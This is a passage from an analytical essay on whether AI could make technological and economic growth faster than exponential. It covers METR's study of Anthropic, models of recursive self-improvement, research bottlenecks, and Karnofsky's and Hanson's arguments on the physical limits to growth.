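The public can't check most of the evidence in the Anthropic report. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but acknowledged that leaving it out makes METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies give it access to their models.

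Including unreleased models also raises the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump in early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged trend.

Another weakness is that the comparison covers a short period. METR compares one year with the nineteen months before it, and warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has the same problem with units and relies on tasks that are easy to check.

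Epoch's public index rose at nearly its usual rate over the same year. This does not contradict METR's study, because the index follows the best released model from any company. Anthropic could have sped up while the others did not, or its fastest progress could be in models that nobody outside the company has tested. If other companies are also speeding up, the index should soon rise clearly faster than 15 points a year, unless they hold their best models back. Until then, METR's study is the best evidence of a recent acceleration, but it covers only one company for one year.

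### Productivity and output

Recent AI progress is not yet visible in world economic growth. The International Monetary Fund puts that growth at a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, about the same as in the decade before the pandemic. In the United States, where the leading AI companies are, output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average since 1947.

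| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | since 2019 | 3.6 times |
| Computing used to train leading AI systems | 2010 to 2022 | 4 times |
| Computing speed per dollar, graphics processors | 2006 to 2021 | 1.3 times |
| World output | 2024 and 2025 | 1.03 times |
| US output per hour | since the end of 2019 | 1.02 times |

The gap between AI progress and economic output is already large in software, where people use AI most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users. As with early steam engines, a gain confined to one industry adds little to national output.

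In a later post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives another reason why smooth progress in AI might not produce smooth growth in output. He argues that people adopt a technology for a job once it is good enough to be worth the cost. Productivity in that job then rises quickly and levels off. Steadily improving AI would cause many such bursts in different industries at different times. Because national figures combine these bursts, they would show an acceleration only if many large industries reached the point of adoption within a few years of one another.

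The computer boom shows how long it can take to notice a change in these figures. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% over the following decade. Quarterly growth often varies by more than that difference, and economists were still arguing in 1999 about whether the improvement would last. The present figures rule out an explosion in output so far, but they can't yet rule out the start of a speed-up as large as the one that began in 1995.

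## Could AI research restart faster-than-exponential growth?

Kremer's loop, in which more output meant more people and more people meant more ideas, weakened when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Projecting the old acceleration into this century therefore requires another way to turn output into researchers. AI could provide one, because a company can spend what its AI systems earn on chips to run more of them.

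80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts rough figures on this. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run. If it could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, each hour of its work would cover its own running cost and pay to run nine more chips for an hour. The returns would fall as AI workers multiplied and competed with one another, and chip factories take years to build. Even so, the new loop would be much quicker than the old one, in which a child fed by a good harvest took about twenty years to grow into an adult inventor.

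In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If AI workers also improved technology, the economy would have the instability that Roodman found in his simulations. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it. They left some questions open, including regulation and physical bottlenecks.

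### A model of ideas

AI software could also improve itself without any new chips. Most models of this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. It is 1 if doubling their number doubles progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls as technology advances. In Jones's account, technology kept growing steadily because the number of researchers kept rising.

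To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency in seven years.

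If AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

This is the general formula for hyperbolic growth with e = λ − β. With C held constant, growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes one year.

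| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.75, β = 0.75 | λ = 0.75, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 16% shorter | the same | 19% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 4.8 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| Formula reaches infinity | after 6.3 years | never | never |

AI has fully automated the research in all three cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion may not follow even once machines can design better machines, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. They are replying to I. J. Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

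Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* distinguishes this threshold from the initial jump in the pace of progress. When AI takes over the research, the number of researchers may rise suddenly, which speeds up progress whatever the values of λ and β. The threshold determines whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows down again. The model also assumes that returns to research worsen as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency, so any explosion eventually ends.

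Much of the disagreement is about λ. The futurist Ramez Naam compares the assumptions in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* An illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4. Naam argues that in the clearest experiments with large teams of AI agents, each doubling of the team adds only a constant or shrinking gain. No fixed positive λ fits such results, because the proportional gain from each doubling keeps falling. If these results hold for AI research in general, the software loop must eventually slow down for any β above zero.

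### How long a research cycle takes

These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time".

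Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time and the gains add up to infinity. A minimum generation time therefore rules this out, however large the gains become, as fixed steps do in the milestone model.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if every cycle brings the same gain, provided the cycles shorten fast enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years, so a gain of one unit per cycle gives infinity within two years. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and no finite gain per cycle can produce an infinity at a fixed date. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough for this, because it can fall towards zero when each cycle brings a larger gain but takes the same time.

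Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = kA ln A, and the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If that logarithm doubles every five years, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches 100 after five years, 10,000 after ten and 100 million after fifteen. Very few cases of the continuous equations behave like this, but once the cycles have a minimum length, such growth is the normal result whenever the gain per cycle rises faster than in proportion to A.

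Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but those improvements soon run out if the model inside stays the same.

For example, suppose that the first cycle takes a year, each one is 10% shorter than the last until they reach a minimum of a month, and every cycle makes the AI 50% better. Without the minimum, the formula would reach infinity after ten years. With it, the cycles shrink to a month after about nine years. The AI then improves by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year, until it nears some ceiling. Growth is much faster than at the start, but a chart would show two exponentials joined by a bend, much like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes.

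The population loop also had a minimum cycle time, because children need years to grow up. A one-month minimum for AI research would be hundreds of times shorter, so the absence of a true singularity is little comfort. Ord himself notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

His result also means that data from a few years can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because whether growth has an end date depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of ability. The unit of measurement matters too, because METR's time horizon could reach infinity if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

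### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit estimate. They ask whether better AI would be enough to speed up progress if the number of human researchers and chips stayed fixed. For progress to speed up, the product of three numbers has to be greater than 1.

The first number is the return to research. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. Efficiency has therefore grown about as fast as research effort, which gives a return of 1.

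The second number is the gain in software efficiency needed to raise the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, by one point. Past data suggest that it is about 15%. To sustain the loop, a one-point rise must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

The third number is how much a one-point rise actually increases productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from the gains that AI engineers report, that it has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that value, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs for acceleration to sustain itself. They think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

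This result depends heavily on the first number, the rate at which efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, from about 2.5-fold a year for the early stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole process. The table uses their formula and changes only this rate. The last row gives Naam's estimate of the same loop.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop (1 is needed) |
|---|---|
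| Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, threefold (their choice) | 0.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, tenfold | 1.2 |
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 |

One of the published estimates would therefore already put the loop above the threshold. But the 9% relies on engineers' own reports, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to it is lower than 1.

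The calculation also leaves out the extra computing that companies buy when better AI earns more money. That computing could supply the missing 0.4. For that to happen, under the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, each one-point rise in the index would have to increase output by about 6%, or somewhat less if part of the money paid for experiments. The index rises by about 14 points a year, so AI would have to roughly double world output every year, which is far faster than the world economy is growing.

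The revenue of the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, or grown by about 8% for each point on the index. If better AI explains most of that growth, a single company's feedback loop could be strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, at least while the company can keep buying chips without driving up their price. This may be why computing for AI has grown so much faster than the economy that pays for it.

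### Naam's case for a weak loop

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger before it can sustain itself, let alone run away. He calls this estimate tentative. He thinks AI will eventually do AI research without people, but he doubts an explosion will follow unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. The company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Based on the Epoch index, the best model then released should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam accepts that the tasks are not the same, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or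 led more than 90% of research tasks, but the company reported none that AI had completed entirely by itself.

OpenAI also used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher as before, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. The reason may be limited computing power more than a lack of ideas, since experiments need computing power of their own, which extra thinking doesn't supply. A researcher with good AI help might also choose better experiments instead of running more.

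The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from spending data. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This implies that β is above zero. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also accepts this, but argues that automated research could grow fast enough to overcome the diminishing returns. Rising costs make an explosion harder, but the outcome still depends on how β compares with λ.

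METR's study of Anthropic attributes most of a recent doubling in the company's pace of progress to AI. This shows that the loop exists, but not that it could continue without more people and chips. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports an objection that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models are improving. Naam adds that Anthropic describes better AI as key to maintaining the current pace. If so, AI may only be keeping progress steady, as electricity and computers did for growth in American income.

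### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar work, because it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and its results can be checked. He expects progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. Today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people, and they run all 168 hours of the week, while people work about 40. Each system would therefore do about 42 times as much as a person, which Patel rounds up to 50.

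There is good evidence for part of this, since AI has improved fastest on work that a computer can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write a huge number of mathematics problems, keep the ones with solutions that prove correct, and train on them. The same method works for much of programming. Where a computer can't check the answers, developers need data from people or from the physical world.

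The need to test ideas limits how much AI can speed up AI research. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but to find out whether a new model design works, researchers have to train a model, and a design that helps a small model may fail on a large one. A system that thinks fifty times as fast still has to wait for the training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with tasks such as making an existing model cheaper to run, where testing takes few resources, and least with new model designs.

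The mathematical breakthrough also took a lot of computing. Naam reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once for 88 hours, which adds up to more hours than one person works in 400 years. He points out that the number of agents measures how many AI researchers OpenAI ran, not how much each contributed. A loop that needs this much computing for each advance could soon run short of chips.

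### Tasks that AI cannot do

Waiting for a training run is one example of a bottleneck. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Farming, for example, became so productive that it shrank to a small share of rich economies, and further gains there now add little to national output.

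The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose AI does a share s of the work m times as fast as people, people do the rest at their old speed, and each part has to wait for the other. Research as a whole then becomes

1/((1 − s) + s/m)

times as fast. The table uses Patel's figure of 50 for m.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
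| 99% | 34 times |
| 100% | 50 times |

At first the bottleneck nearly cancels the gain from automation, which may be why AI has so far changed research less than its speed would suggest. But automating the last tenth of the work adds far more than automating the first nine-tenths. Modest results today are therefore weak evidence about the effects of full automation. They also give no reason to expect full automation soon, since the last tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI.

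Bottlenecks can also turn an explosion into a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that relies on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computation and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls only from 2 units to 1.01. Progress looks explosive for a while and then almost stops, unless AI learns to improve the other algorithm too. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

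AI could even become explosively better at improving AI without much effect on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities used to improve AI narrow and those that raise economic output broad. Only narrow abilities affect whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. Algorithms for training models are relatively easy to test, so AI might surpass people at improving them while still lacking enough data to run a hospital or a building site.

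### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who had measured two centuries of progress in computing, proposed using economic statistics to look for signs of a coming explosion. The argument in his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* depends on whether information technology can replace other inputs, above all labour. If it can, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Consumers should also be spending a growing share of their money on the goods that information technology is making cheaper. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

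His data end before the current AI systems appeared, but American productivity growth is still close to its long-run average. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

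These figures are good evidence that the loop through the whole economy has not restarted. But they would not reveal a narrow loop inside a few AI companies, which employ a tiny part of the workforce. Such a loop could run for years before it showed up in national productivity.

### A century in a decade

Technology could also advance much faster without crossing any of these thresholds. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in their 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI does grows more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI's share of the combined effort is small, but once it rivals the human share, the combined effort starts to grow nearly as fast as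 AI's.

The ideas model shows how much extra research this would take. If research effort grows by 4% a year, it rises about 50-fold over a century. Fitting the same rise into ten years would require growth of about 48% a year. Once that faster growth was under way, technology would advance roughly as far in ten years as it otherwise would in a hundred. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, lists much faster trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability, for example, has fallen about tenfold a year since 2022. At that rate, the same budget could pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after two years.

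This calculation doesn't require λ to be greater than β, because effort comes from outside the loop, through more chips and cheaper models. It only requires the trends to last until AI can do most kinds of research, and for some years after that. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem here than for software, since a century of progress includes medicines and machines as well as programs. For example, adding researchers doesn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

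If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, growth would accelerate during the transition and then settle at a much higher rate for as long as AI's research effort kept growing. On a chart of the last 10,000 years, this would look the same as an explosion.

### Does the difference matter?

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that people worry too much about which of these will happen. In three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If AI keeps improving at the same steady rate, he expects it to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. It would look like a god to the people living then, whether or not it had redesigned itself.

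He also doubts that slowing AI down would prevent an explosion. If an explosion begins once AI reaches a certain level of ability, halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require stopping progress completely, which he thinks is impossible.

Smith is right that smooth growth can reach the same level as an explosion, but an explosion leaves people less time to respond. If research had become ten times as fast, fifty years of change could arrive in the five years a government might spend passing and enforcing one law. Smith concedes that slowing down might help if AI improves steadily, because safety research could then catch up. Since he expects steady progress to be about as dangerous as an explosion, his argument supports slowing down more than he acknowledges.

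## How long can growth at today's rate last?

Even if AI never speeds up growth, the world economy can't keep growing at its present rate for very long on the scale of human history. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *This Can't Go On*, using two charts of the same output data. The chart starting in 1950 shows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which suggests that growth will continue at the same rate, while the chart starting in 5000 BC shows a jagged line that keeps getting steeper.

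Karnofsky then extends the axis forward. If output grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it increases by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Dividing a generous estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. After 8,200 years of growth at today's rate, each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Nobody could fetch more atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, since even light would travel only 8,200 light-years. The arithmetic is right, and the result depends little on the estimated number of atoms. If the galaxy had a thousand times as many, growth could continue for only about 350 years longer.

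Robin Hanson had made the argument in 2009, in *Limits To Growth*, using the faster growth rate of the whole world economy. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Slower growth only postpones the problem, because one doubling per century still gives a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰ after a million years. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a later book in which Hanson gives 10³⁰⁰⁰ for a million years of growth at the last century's rates. A doubling every 15 years would give about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so his figure is far too low and understates his case.

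### Energy and waste heat

Energy use reaches its limits much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming as

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − a)S))^(1/4) − 1].

Here T₀ is the Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and a is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Q is the heat from technology, now about 0.04 watts per square metre. The warming effect of greenhouse gases is nearly 70 times as large.

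But energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. At that rate, Q would reach 20 watts per square metre in about 315 years and warm the planet by 6 °C. One modelling study that Balbi and Lingam cite found that rapid warming of this size might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 2.3% a year, the formula has the average temperature reaching the boiling point of water after 408 years. This agrees with a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which UC San Diego summarises as "just beyond 400 years". Murphy wanted to show that energy use can't keep growing as it has, and did not mean the figure as a prediction.

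Clean energy doesn't remove the problem, because fusion power also ends up as heat. Solar power adds less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but dark panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Sunlight is also limited. Perfectly efficient panels covering every continent and ocean would supply about 8,500 times as much energy as people use now, and at 2% growth a year, energy use would reach that limit in less than five centuries.

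| Limit | What grows | Rate a year | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | energy use | 2% | 315 years |
| Perfect solar panels cover the Earth | energy use | 2% | 460 years |
| People use the energy of every star in the galaxy | energy use | 2.3% | 2,500 years |
| One of today's economies per atom in the solar system | output | 2% | 6,600 years |
| One of today's economies per atom in the galaxy | output | 2% | 8,100 years |

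The 2,500 years come from a calculation that Karnofsky cites.

### How brief is the period of fast growth?

Karnofsky expects the present pattern to end in one of three ways: growth fades, a catastrophe wrecks the economy, or growth speeds up until it hits the limits. Faster growth would hit them sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month could do so for at most 20. Even 20 years is generous, because nobody could reach more than a few nearby stars in that time. With only the solar system's atoms, monthly doubling could continue for less than 16 years.

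He concludes that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, and perhaps the fastest. That makes this century unusual whether or not AI speeds up growth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* similarly concludes that growth must be close to zero for most of the future.

But 80 centuries are brief only compared with a very long future. They would be less than 1% of the next million years. If civilisation lasted only another 5,000 years, though, the number of atoms wouldn't stop 2% growth from continuing throughout. Limits on energy would end this growth much sooner, but only if output can't keep growing without more energy.

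### More value from the same matter

Expanding into space would not sustain 2% growth for long either. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* points out that the space people can reach at the speed of light grows with the cube of time. If matter is spread evenly, the supply within reach grows at a yearly rate of 3/t, where t is years since the expansion began. That rate is 2% after 150 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Any growth beyond that would have to come from getting more value out of each atom.

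The economist Bryan Caplan saw no reason why growth could not continue forever in simulations if people came to accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote on Econlib (2009) in response to Hanson's first remarks on the subject.

Hanson replied by asking how much anyone would give up for such a life. Suppose a person at subsistence level, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, can either have today's average income for certain, which is about 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence if every die shows a 1. The certain income gives a satisfaction of √20, or about 4.5, while the gamble gives an expected satisfaction of 10⁷⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁹ = 10, so this person should roll the dice. Hanson doubts that any experience could be good enough to make a human take that gamble.

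Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, tries to be as generous as possible to Caplan's side. Suppose that the best single second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. Then imagine a year made up entirely of such seconds, and a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% would reach this total in about 9,000 years, less than nine centuries after it had reached one of today's economies per atom. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 years because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but with exponential growth a tenfold error matters little.)

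He admits that this isn't a proof. His argument also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever makes output valuable, and official statistics may not measure that. Statisticians calculate long-run growth by comparing neighbouring years and multiplying the results, so nobody has to compare a life today with one 8,000 years from now. Computing has become more than a trillion times cheaper since the days of human clerks, but this hasn't made anyone's life a trillion times better. Recorded output could perhaps grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ without life improving by anything like that much. The argument is therefore strong against endless growth in how good life is, but weaker against endless growth in recorded output.

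### Growth that fades by itself

Growth may slow down long before it reaches any physical limit. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studies total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists usually assume that it grows exponentially. Philippon finds that it grows in a straight line:

A(t) = A₀ + bt.

Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Because the total grew while the yearly increase stayed the same, the growth rate fell from 2.5% to about 1% over sixty years. If productivity kept rising by the same amount each year for 8,200 years, it would reach about 74 times its 2019 level, instead of the 10⁷⁰ times that a constant growth rate would produce.

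The evidence that American productivity has grown linearly since 1947 is fairly good. Philippon's linear model forecast it better than the exponential one, by a margin that occurred in only 2% to 4% of simulations of exponential growth. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon also favour the linear model and find that professional forecasts are consistent with it. However, the same online discussion cites a critique that found exponential models better over longer periods and attributed the recent result mostly to how the two models treat errors.

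In his longer record, Philippon also finds that the yearly increase in productivity suddenly became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He links these breaks to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Over a long period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks like acceleration. AI could cause another break, and a straight line fitted to the years since 1930 can't rule that out.

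A shrinking population could also end growth. Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas is behind most models of AI research, considers this in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose that ideas come from people and that the population falls by 1% a year forever. Humanity's entire future would then contain only as many years of life, and so only as much research, as a population that stayed at today's size would provide in a century. In Jones's model, living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero, a result he calls the Empty Planet. World population is still growing, and AI researchers might replace the missing people, so this outcome is far from certain.

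Both accounts are consistent with Karnofsky's claim that present growth is temporary. They suggest that it could fade within a century or two, long before the number of atoms in the galaxy would limit it.

### What a distant limit says about the next decade

Some readers told Karnofsky that a limit a few thousand years away didn't concern them yet. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that he tries to look at history like an observer who is billions of years old, to whom growth at the current level has only just begun. This explains why he finds the period strange, but it doesn't help predict when it will end. If growth at this rate must end within the next 8,200 years, and every decade is equally likely, the chance that it ends in the next decade is 1 in 820, so the argument provides almost no evidence about the 2030s.

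The same reasoning gives a much closer limit for spending on AI. Spending on computing for the largest AI systems had to roughly triple each year between 2010 and 2022. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it will exceed today's world output, somewhat more than $100 trillion, within 11 years. Starting from $10 million would add only about four years. This source of AI progress must therefore slow fairly soon, unless AI makes the economy enormously larger first. Better software could still keep progress going.

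### Why the early part of a curve doesn't reveal its ceiling

Growth must level off eventually, but the level is hard to predict early on. A logistic curve is almost exponential while it is far below its ceiling, so early data can be used to estimate the growth rate but contain very little information about the ceiling.

The table compares four curves that all start at 1. The two logistic curves and the exponential initially double every two years. The hyperbola follows dA/dt = 0.318 × A^1.05 and reaches infinity after about 63 years.

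| Year | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32 | 32 |
| 16 | 204 | 250 | 256 | 356 |
| 20 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 | 2,120 |
| 28 | 942 | 6,210 | 16,400 | 132,000 |
| 40 | 999 | 9,910 | 1.05 million | 610 million |

After ten years, when both logistic curves have risen roughly 32-fold, they differ by less than 3%, even though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. METR's recent time horizons could be wrong by a factor of two. With errors that large, nobody could tell these curves apart until about year 20, when the lower one is halfway to its ceiling.

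*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes another family of S-shaped curves, which are exactly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point would not be enough to determine how high the ceiling is.

Forecasters who fit S-curves to growing quantities tend to place the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, so the slowdown always seems about to start. In Kelly's mirage, by contrast, the explosion always seems near. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has continued to rise. A paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict 14 million COVID-19 infections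 in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that some researchers don't trust any estimate of a growth ceiling made before the midpoint of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a minimum, or finding the ceiling from independent knowledge. For example, the size of the population limits how many people a disease can infect. The number of atoms in the galaxy also limits the economy, but that limit is too distant to help predict when growth will slow.

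The early part of an S-curve can also be hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a hyperbola might match AI progress only briefly and still cover an enormous range of ability, because growth is so fast near the end. So a ceiling on AI would not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

### How the present will look later

If growth continues, the present surge will one day look small. After another 350 years at 2% a year, output would be about 1,000 times what it is now, and everything up to 2026 would fit into the bottom thousandth of a chart with a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the present would be one point on a long straight line.

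They are wrong if this period turns out to be the steepest part of the curve. Suppose output grows by 2% a year until 2126 and then stays level for 10,000 years. In Roodman's figures, output rose about 460-fold between 10,000 BC and 1820, and in this scenario it would rise about 800-fold between 1820 and 2126. On a logarithmic chart of the whole span, those three centuries would take up just over 1% of the width and more than half of the height. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the bends in this one would reflect real changes in the growth rate.

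Kelly expected people drawing charts in 3006 to see the same thing as people today. That would require growth to continue until then, and at 2% a year, world output would reach about 270 million times its present level. If growth stops well before then, the charts of 3006 will show a real bend close to our time.
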